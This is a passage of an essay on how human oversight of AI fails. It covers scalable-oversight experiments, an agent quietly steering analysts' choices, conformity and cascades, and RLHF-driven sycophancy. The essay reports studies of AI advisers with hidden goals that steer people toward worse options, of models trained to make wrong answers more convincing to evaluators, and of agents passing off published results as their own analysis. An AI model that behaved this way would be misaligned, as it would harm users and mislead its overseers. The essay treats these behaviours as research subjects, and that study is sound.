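These results were disappointing partly because an earlier experiment had gone so well. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested sandwiching, an approach Ajeya Cotra had proposed. Researchers choose a task at which the AI is better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and the researchers measure their success against answers that experts would accept. The participants stand in for people in a future where nobody is more expert than the AI.

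Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others were about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. With the assistant's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did by themselves.

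The experiment was small, with five people working on each set of 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for performing too well. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% unaided, while the others scored 57%. The exclusion makes sense in an experiment about people who know less than the AI, but it means the results come from eight participants.

Recchia's team reviewed the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. This suggests that people often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they did not. Participants, however, thought they had succeeded by cross-examining the assistant.

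A person who answers the questions they know and copies the AI on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without evaluating any arguments. For example, on a test of 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest will score 55 on average. If an AI is right 60% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others, this strategy will score about 76. But if a newer model gets all 40 of the questions the person knows right and 50 of the others, the strategy will score 90, the same as the AI alone, because the person catches none of its ten mistakes.

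The transcripts do not prove that people worked this way, since harder questions could have caused both the longer conversations and the wrong answers. The explanation also fails for the story questions, where the length of the conversation was unrelated to success. Participants could not have known those answers in advance, yet with the assistant's help they still did better than the assistant alone. They may have been good at picking out what was relevant from the parts of a story the assistant had found, which is useful but different from catching an expert's mistakes.

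Recchia and colleagues did not reproduce the early success in their own experiment with a chat assistant. They gave 192 people four questions each, in the same subjects as their main experiment, and the AI was right on three of the four. People who saw no other material got 69% right after talking to the AI, significantly worse than the AI's own 75%.

Other participants first read two arguments by the AI, one for each answer. They scored 73% overall and did better than the rest when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. However, their stated probabilities were less accurate overall. Reading both sides made them less willing to trust an AI that was usually right.

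In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the AI had originally given the wrong one. In 20 of them, the AI itself switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40 others, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from what the AI said, or both. Looking for contradictions is a reasonable way to question an unreliable model, but it would help little against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

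### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

All of these questions had a right answer, but professionals also have to make choices with no right answer, such as what to measure or which cases to include. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, an agent may write the code and run the numbers but the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom* with 50 people who analyse cause and effect for a living.

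Each analyst spent about an hour working with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, on data about a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advice service for its farms. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or close it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% to justify the service.

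The work involved four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, each with two reasonable options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for the money spent on running the farm |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
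| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | All equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Close it |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst on each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, to falsify nothing, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flip, and none guessed.

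The analysts chose the agent's option on 86% of the four analytical decisions. A coin flip had determined which option the agent favoured, so analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it 50% of the time on average. An analyst was therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86% versus 14%).

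KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, links this to anchoring. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, and on 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

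Anchoring may be only part of the explanation. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel gave people a number without reasons, whereas the agent gave honest reasons for its answer. Some analysts may have found its arguments convincing, and others may have gone along with the agent to save time. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know which. The arguments were incomplete, though, because the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

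The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend something if the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the earlier choices had already done much to shape the recommendation. For example, if the service raises yield per hectare by 5% but also raises farms' costs by 4%, an analyst who measures yield per hectare will report a gain above the board's threshold, while one who measures yield relative to cost will report a gain of about 1% and probably recommend closing the service.

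The researchers found some evidence of this indirect influence. The agent's coin-flip preferences on the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This exploratory analysis covered only 50 recommendations, so the 82% could be partly luck.

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from adjusting their analysis to suit the results, and late registration gives weaker protection. Such adjustments seem unlikely to have produced an effect as large as 72 points, but they might have affected a borderline result such as the one on recommendations.

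The agent also made serious errors less common. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Unless the analysts who worked without it were much less skilled, giving up the agent would have been a bad way to protect the analysts' independence.

Neither research experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence on the analysts. In the study by Ma and colleagues, by contrast, experts were more likely than novices to break the task into parts and scrutinise the agent's output. One possible reason for the difference is that people scrutinise work to find mistakes, and neither option here was a mistake. The analysts also knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience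 of analytical work. Specialists in agriculture might have had firmer views about what to measure.

### When both options are defensible

Analysts did not over-rely on the agent by choosing an option it preferred, because neither option was wrong. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on reliance generally assumes a right answer, and that their experiment deliberately had none.

There is a good case that the analysts did nothing wrong. If two methods are equally sound, an analyst with no preference could reasonably flip a coin. Letting the agent choose is no worse, and it saves time for problems that do have a right answer. It also isn't a bias to change your mind when a colleague gives you good reasons.

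The case against them is that an identical analyst with identical data would usually have made the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way, so the choice depended on something other than the evidence. This is the content-independence in Zagzebski's account of authority, and it defeats the purpose when an employer is paying for a separate judgement.

Some of the options also reflected different values. Whether to measure production per hectare or per pound spent depends on what the cooperative cares about, and whether to weight farms equally depends on how much it cares about small ones. An analyst who leaves such choices to an agent lets it make value judgments that the cooperative's members should probably have made.

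The strongest reason to call the result a bias is that analysts who always followed the agent were just as sure of their recommendations as everyone else. The evidence supported either method, but analysts did not have grounds to be very sure of a recommendation that might have changed with the method. An analyst could have followed the agent on every decision without bias by reporting how the result would differ under the alternatives.

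Turner worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices that its author hardly considered. A reviewer who checks it for errors will find correct code and a respectable method. KIberblick similarly argues that organisations treat a professional's signature as evidence of independent judgement, but that this evidence is weaker when an agent may have made the main choices.

### Why people do not notice

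After finishing, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed that this kind of gap arises because people often cannot observe what causes their judgements. When asked for a reason, they look for a plausible one, much as an outsider would, and sincerely report it. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

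People don't think to explain their liking for a pair of stockings by its position, because that would be a silly reason. Similarly, "the agent said so" is a poor reason for choosing a statistical method, and an analyst looking for a better one had just heard several from the agent. Those reasons would come to mind easily and sound professional.

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found a similar effect among estate agents in Tucson, Arizona. The agents visited a house and received ten-page information packs that were identical except for the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. The asking prices differed by $18,000 and the average valuations by about $7,400, or 41% as much. For business students with no experience of selling houses, the figure was 48%.

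Experience had therefore reduced the effect only a little. Yet few of the estate agents listed the asking price among their main considerations, and they were less willing than the students to admit that it had influenced them. It was reasonable to give the price some weight, since it usually reflects something about the house, but the agents described their own reasoning inaccurately. An expert can always give professional reasons for a valuation, which may make it harder to see what else affected it.

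The analysts may have been more aware of the agent's influence than the 15% suggests. Justifying a method means explaining its merits, so some analysts may have known that an argument came from the agent and seen no reason to say so. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately, and nearly half did not rate the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The figures show that written justifications are a poor record of an AI's influence, whether or not the writers knew about it.

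People can also miss an AI's influence when it leads them to a worse choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and some of these also used established persuasion techniques.

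The advisers with a hidden goal made the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five to eight times higher. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one. The lower ratings suggest that a few people sensed a problem, but an employer who relied on staff to report unhelpful advice would have heard no complaint from about four in five of the people the advice misled.

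Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues could measure that influence because the agents they gave to different analysts had different preferences. An ordinary employer has no such comparison. When the researchers let the agent choose without instructions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts at many organisations using the same model could therefore all favour the same options, each with good reasons for doing so.

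## Conformity, groupthink and shared mistakes

Organisations often add reviewers to guard against one reviewer's mistakes. An extra reviewer helps only if they could have reached a different conclusion. People who work together, or who have all seen the same AI answer, may agree for reasons that have little to do with the case.

Suppose a bank's credit committee is considering an AI's recommendation to lend to a builder. One member thinks the builder's cash flow is too weak but votes for the loan anyway. Psychologists call this normative conformity if the member is going along with the group to be accepted, for example to avoid annoying colleagues. The member still thinks the loan is a mistake and would probably oppose it in a secret ballot. A secret ballot would not help if the member had instead decided that four colleagues were unlikely to have all missed the problem. This is called informational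 conformity, which means going along with others because they may know better.

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for what happens when a cohesive group's desire for agreement overrides its appraisal of alternatives. A committee affected by groupthink might treat doubts about the AI as disloyalty and never consider other uses for the money. In an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices and stop using their own evidence, even without loyalty or pressure to agree. If the committee members vote in turn, the later votes may therefore contain no new information about the builder.

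### Asch's lines

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the classic experiments on conformity. Groups of seven to nine male students looked at a line on one card and said aloud which of three lines on another card had the same length. In each group, all but one were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they unanimously gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke.

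People make mistakes on Asch's line-judgment task less than 1% of the time when there is no group pressure. Under pressure, his 123 participants accepted the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while some did nearly every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticizes textbooks for presenting this as a story about conformity, although roughly two-thirds of the answers under pressure were independent.

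Interviews afterwards showed both kinds of conformity. Some participants had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right", while others saw their disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Some suspected that the rest were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

The size of the majority mattered only up to a point. Participants gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but still only 31.2% against fifteen. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. With one partner who answered truthfully, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Errors fell to 9% even when the dissenter was wrong and chose a line that was further off than the majority's. But if the partner joined the majority halfway through, participants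 then yielded about as often as those who had never had a partner.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and analysed the results from 202. Each participant sat with five people who were secretly working for the researchers. Participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time when the others did. Paying one Swiss franc for each right answer reduced this to 25%. An earlier review found the same 25% average across 44 close replications that did not focus on payment. The same participants in Bern then answered five political questions after hearing the others' unanimous views. For example, 72% wanted trade unions to have more power when the others did, compared with 29% when the others did not. Across the five questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points.

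Reviewing expert AI work is usually harder than comparing lines, and this may change how incentives affect conformity. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment in which 90 people identified suspects after hearing two others give wrong answers. The chance of a $20 reward roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. People who badly want to be right will trust their own judgment if they can see the answer, but may rely more on others if they can't. The groups in that experiment were small, and other studies of payment have given conflicting results. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that raising the stakes will always make reviewers more independent.

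### Janis and his critics

Janis, in *Groupthink*, asked how a group as talented as President Kennedy's advisers could have approved the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He compared it with other American failures, including the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He found eight symptoms:

| Symptom | One of Janis's examples |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The admiral at Pearl Harbor joked about losing track of Japan's aircraft carriers |
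| Explaining away warnings | Officials expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to peace talks and, if it didn't, another four weeks |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Kennedy moved to the next item after a senator's objections, without asking for reactions |
| Stereotyped views of opponents | Kennedy's advisers assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Cuba's air force |
| Pressure on dissenters | President Johnson greeted a doubter as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
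| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger opposed the invasion in a memorandum but kept largely quiet in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his two most senior colleagues held very different assumptions about the plan |
| "Mindguards" who keep bad news out | The Secretary of State did not pass on the objections of three officials |

Janis thought these advisers had absorbed the group's norms so thoroughly that they softened their criticism even in their own minds. He did not think they were mainly afraid of punishment. If he was right, groupthink would be harder to detect than ordinary normative conformity, because there may be no private objection to uncover. Schlesinger fits this account poorly, because he had a private objection and wrote it down.

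*Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) summarises the conditions that, according to Janis's later theory, produce groupthink. The group must be at least moderately cohesive. The risk then rises if the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a preferred answer, lacks methodical procedures or consists of people with similar backgrounds and ideologies. Stress also raises the risk, for instance when the group faces an outside threat and has little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

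Critics have found little evidence that cohesion leads to groupthink, although Janis considered it the most important condition. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed historical case studies and 11 laboratory studies. In several experiments cohesion made no difference, and in others members of cohesive groups censored themselves less. An analysis of ten historical decisions found that groupthink was linked to faults in a group's structure and procedures but not to cohesion. A directive leader was a better predictor than cohesion. Groups with such leaders generally discussed fewer facts and considered fewer solutions, although in one study they considered more solutions.

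Esser is fairly sympathetic to the theory and suggests that the experiments may have failed to create real cohesion. Telling strangers that their personalities are compatible does not make them as close as a president's inner circle. Aldag is much harsher. He cites an experiment from 2000 that tested 23 of the model's predictions. It supported two and found statistically significant results in the opposite direction for seven others. The participants were playing roles, so the results may not apply to decisions on war, but it is hard to defend a theory that holds only in situations where experiments are impossible.

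Aldag also objects to calling any bad group decision groupthink, because the word then explains nothing. The narrower claim that a leader can limit discussion by announcing a preference has reasonable support and doesn't depend on the rest of the groupthink model.

### How sensible reviewers can all follow a wrong answer

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory of information cascades in 1992. A cascade can begin with an AI's answer if reviewers know the AI is usually right.

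Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. Each reviewer has some evidence of their own, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Yes and no are equally likely at the start, and everyone's mistakes are independent. The strength of each piece of evidence is easiest to compare in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence can then be added and subtracted:

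- AI's answer: ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.20
- One reviewer's evidence: ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Suppose the AI answers yes but the first reviewer's evidence favours no. The balance is 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35 in favour of yes, so the AI has about a 79% chance of being right and the reviewer should answer yes.

The second reviewer sees two yeses. But the first reviewer would have said yes whatever their own evidence had been, so their answer adds no information, just as a second expert who always agrees with the first adds none in Goldman's example. The second reviewer is therefore in the same position as the first and should also say yes, as should every reviewer after that. Even if a hundred reviewers all had evidence pointing to no, they would all say yes, and nobody would find out what their evidence showed.

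If the first three reviewers had written down what their own evidence suggested before hearing from anyone else, three noes would have outweighed the AI (3 × 0.85 = 2.54, using unrounded figures). The AI's chance of being right would then be about 41%. With only two noes, the AI would still have had a 62% chance of being right.

Independence helps modestly in this example. The AI gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. Suppose five reviewers record their views separately, and the organisation overturns the AI only when at least four of them disagree with it, which is the best rule here. The panel would correct about 53 of the wrong answers and overturn about 28 right ones, leaving about 75 errors. If the reviewers instead spoke in turn after seeing the AI's answer, all 100 errors would remain.

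The cascade also creates false confidence. A manager who saw the AI and five reviewers agree, and assumed all six had judged independently, would put the odds of a right answer at about 620 to one. The true odds are still nine to one, because only the AI's answer contributed any information.

Without the AI, five independent reviewers who were each right 70% of the time would reach a correct majority about 84% of the time:

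10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If all five copied one source that was right 70% of the time, their majority would be right 70% of the time. The difference is larger in how often all five would be wrong together, which is about one case in 400 for independent reviewers and three in ten for the copiers. Even the independent majority is less accurate than the AI in this example. The bank would do better to combine the reviewers' views with the AI's answer than to replace that answer with a vote.

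Real reviewers can escape a cascade by explaining their reasons, because colleagues then learn what each of them knows as well as what each decided. A specialist whose own evidence was right 95% of the time would also break it by overruling the AI. A stubborn reviewer might break it too, because people who give advice too little weight make more mistakes of their own, but the group can learn from their answers. If the AI were right only 65% of the time, the first reviewer should follow their own evidence. Improving the AI can therefore stop reviewers from adding their own evidence to the group's decision, even though each of them is behaving sensibly.

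### Groups of robots

An AI cannot make a reviewer unpopular, so machines might produce little normative conformity. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Children conform, adults resist*, using Asch's line-judging task. Sixty adults did the task alone, with three people, or with three small humanoid robots, and both groups gave wrong answers on some rounds. Adults were less accurate when the human group was wrong, but the robots had no detectable effect.

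The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, some alone and some with the robots. Children sitting with the robots did worse than those working alone when the robots were wrong, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer. Choosing at random between the two wrong lines would have produced a match about 50% of the time. The children did no worse on rounds where the robots were right, so the strangeness of the situation does not explain the result.

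Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with a human group, so we cannot tell whether the robots influenced them more or less than other children would have. Each group of adults had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a small effect, and adults might respond differently to adult-sized robots. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots.

Adults can conform to robots in other circumstances. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) contrasts an experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues, who found no significant conformity to a group of robots, with one by Salomons and colleagues, who found conformity using a different version of Asch's task. The uncertainty of the task may matter, since earlier research suggests that people resist robots on simple visual questions but follow them more on uncertain ones, such as judging emotions. We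 would expect this if adults conform to machines mostly for information. It also makes the result with the lines less reassuring for oversight, because an overseer would have little need for an AI on questions that easy.

### Several AIs that agree

An organisation can easily ask several AIs the same question. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied how people use the answers. The study recruited 348 people in Japan, 260 of them for the main experiment, and asked each person to make 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants made their own prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and a language model wrote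 the explanation for its advice.

Three AIs helped more than one in two of the tasks. In the income task, for example, average accuracy rose from about 71% to 74%. Five AIs did no better than three. Agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect on what people did. The table shows what happened with three AIs when participants had first disagreed with the majority of the panel:

| Task | Kept own right answer: AIs unanimous | Kept own right answer: one AI dissented | Switched to the right answer: AIs unanimous | Switched to the right answer: one AI dissented |
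|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so a dissenting AI always took the participant's side. When the participant was right, it was in effect the truthful partner from Asch's experiment. But it encouraged participants just as much when they were wrong, so they switched to right answers less often. The dissenter made participants more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad, and in cases of initial disagreement, their final answers were no more accurate with a dissenter than without one.

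The comparison is imperfect because Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose at random which questions the AIs would agree on, and the AIs presumably agreed more often on easier questions. The effect was also less clear in panels of five, where a single dissenter did not significantly change how often people kept their own correct answers.

Participants reported little social pressure. Those with three AIs gave average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 when asked whether the AIs had seemed pushy or put pressure on them. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational style had no significant effect on how much people relied on them. Most participants probably followed unanimous panels because they took the agreement as evidence that the answer was right. One wrote that after the AIs had repeatedly disagreed with them, "the majority seemed more correct". A few said they felt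 they had to go along.

Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on whether the advisers judge independently. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, they will be right about 93% of the time when they all agree. But these AIs had learned from the same 500 examples, so they were likely to share mistakes. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that anyone can set up many AI agents that draw on the same data, so the number of agents that hold an opinion may not be evidence that it is right.

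People may also follow a group of agents without liking the result. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied mixed groups of people and AI agents that had to agree on a description. Participants were generally reluctant to adopt wording they thought had come from an AI, but were more willing when it was close to what the group was already saying. People were most willing to adopt the agents' wording, and least satisfied with the final description, when agents made up a large share of the group. An employer who checked only whether everyone had agreed would miss this dissatisfaction.

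### Many analysts and one model

If thousands of reviewers consult the same model, their mistakes may become more alike even if they never meet. The evidence for this is mixed.

Two experiments described earlier suggest that using AI may reduce variety. In the experiment by Recchia's team, people who saw the AI's answers had more similar scores. In Anthropic's study of analysts, the agent usually favoured the same methods when left to choose.

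Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found much more variety. They had AI agents based on four language models test one fixed hypothesis on each of three datasets. The agents chose how to clean the data, which factors to adjust for and which statistical model to use. After an AI auditor removed invalid analyses, 3,303 of the 4,946 remained, and these often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Human analysts also disagree. In the study that supplied one of the three datasets, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

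A shared model can therefore produce different answers. But Bertran and colleagues had encouraged variety by making the models' word choices more random and by varying the prompts, from some that called the hypothesis implausible to others that openly urged the agent to search for results that supported it. The share of valid analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset.

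This suggests another way for colleagues to make the same mistake. If everyone on a team hopes that a product is safe and words their questions accordingly, their agents may all lean towards concluding that it is. The team would see several separate analyses with different code but similar conclusions. Bertran and colleagues showed that wording can move an agent's conclusions this far, but they did not study the questions real teams ask.

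They also found a more direct source of shared error. In early trials with the football data, agents often stated the published conclusion before looking at the data, and some reported the published results as their own. Ten such reports would look like ten replications, but they would all come from one study in the models' training data, so an error in that study would appear in all ten.

### Pressure to agree inside organisations

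Much less is known about pressure to agree inside organisations that build or deploy AI, and documented findings are easy to confuse with conjecture.

The best-documented cases of groupthink come from outside AI. In 1986 NASA launched the shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart, killing its crew. Esser and a colleague classified 88 statements from the official accident report as evidence for or against some element of groupthink. Twice as many statements were evidence for groupthink as against it, and the ratio rose during the last 24 hours before the launch. The researchers knew the outcome, which may have affected how they read the statements. In the laboratory, groups required to decide unanimously made worse choices than groups that could decide by majority. Researchers have also found that group members held accountable for a decision had more difficulty agreeing and were less willing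 to take risks.

The claim that AI companies suffer from groupthink is conjecture. Some plausibly meet several of Janis's conditions, since their staff may share a strong belief in the company's mission, keep their work secret from outsiders and feel threatened by competitors. But cohesion is the part of the theory with the least support, so a close-knit and enthusiastic workforce is poor evidence of bad decisions. The research on leaders gives a better reason for concern, because it suggests that a chief executive who announces a release date before the safety reviewers have reported may get a narrower discussion than one who waits. That is an extrapolation from experiments with small groups, often of students, to companies with thousands of employees.

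A similar conjecture concerns organisations that buy AI. Doctors may be reluctant to report a diagnostic system's mistakes if their hospital has spent heavily on it, especially if their managers chose it. The survey of Canadian judges and lawyers mentioned earlier documents a related kind of self-protection, but it does not document pressure from colleagues to agree.

To test these conjectures, researchers would need to compare what staff thought before a decision with what they said when the group made it. Meeting minutes would not be enough. Schlesinger said almost nothing in Kennedy's cabinet room, which could easily have passed for agreement, and the clearest evidence that he disagreed is the memorandum he had written beforehand.

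## Systems trained to win human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's ratings, so the raters' shared mistakes can spread to everything the model later produces.

### From ratings to rewards

The usual process has four steps:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer.
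3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score.
4. The first model answers many more questions, and developers adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers need the reward model because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer produced in training. The model is trained on data that show which answers people chose but not why. If raters tend to choose long answers, it will give long answers higher scores, whether or not they are better.

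Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a preference can grow during training. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. A common type of reward model assumes that the scores of two answers, A and B, are related to people's choices like this:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

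Suppose a user wrongly believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer agrees and another politely corrects the mistake. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the reward model will score it higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

In an idealised version of the last step, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees with the user by e^(β × 0.41), where β measures how hard the developers push for high scores. If the model agreed 10% of the time before training, it agrees 14% of the time afterwards when β is 1, 46% when β is 5 and 87% when β is 10. The model can therefore agree with the user far more often than the raters preferred.

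Random mistakes by raters do much less harm than a shared bias, which can reverse the training signal if it is strong enough. Suppose raters prefer the correction 90% of the time when they are attentive, but choose at random on a fifth of the questions. The random choices weaken the signal, but raters still prefer the correction 82% of the time overall, so the reward model will give it the higher score.

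Shapira and colleagues also show that a bias has little effect on a model that almost never agreed with the false belief before training. If the model agreed only once in 10,000 answers, even a β of 10 would raise this to about 0.6%, because training has so few agreeing answers to build on.

### More approval without more accuracy

The same process can reward answers for looking right. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of right answers, 20% of plainly wrong ones and 70% of wrong ones that are polished enough to look right. Before training, 60% of a model's answers are right, 36% are plainly wrong and 4% are polished but wrong. The table compares what happens if training turns every plain error into a polished one with what happens if it turns most of the plain errors into right answers.

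| | Before training | Errors polished | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Plainly wrong | 36% | 0% | 6% |
| Polished but wrong | 4% | 40% | 4% |
| Reviewers approve | 58% | 76% | 76% |
| Share of errors accepted | 25% | 70% | 40% |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 83% | 63% | 95% |

Approval rises from 58% to 76% whether accuracy stays at 60% or rises to 90%, so a developer who looked only at approval could not tell the two cases apart. When training only makes wrong answers more convincing, rejections also become less useful, because the share of rejected answers that are wrong falls from about 71% to half.

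The share of errors that reviewers accept is also an unreliable guide. It rises from 25% to 40% even though no wrong answer has become more convincing, because training has corrected the errors that were easy to spot and left a higher proportion of polished ones.

In this example, replacing an unpolished wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of approval by 60 percentage points, compared with 50 for polishing the wrong answer. Training therefore favours accuracy when the model can find the right answer, but still rewards polish when it cannot.

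### Assertive answers in 2023

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gave early evidence that raters reward the wrong things. One group of crowdworkers rated answers from several language models for overall quality, and another group marked specific faults, such as repetition, irrelevance and false statements. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training a model on these ratings would therefore discourage such refusals more than factual errors.

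The researchers then told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who rated the answers. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers carefully themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

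Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality. Assertiveness may have raised the ratings, but better answers may also sound more assertive. Llama 2, which its developer had trained on a large amount of human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with the same rated quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in other ways too.

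### A disputed experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small model to answer two-option questions about stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

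The researchers used two reward models for the stories, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

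| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This avoids the problem in the worked example, where reviewers looked worse because easy errors had been corrected. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the results for programs.

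Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged the story results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the original code cut the stories so drastically that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough text to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story, so they could not tell right answers from wrong ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

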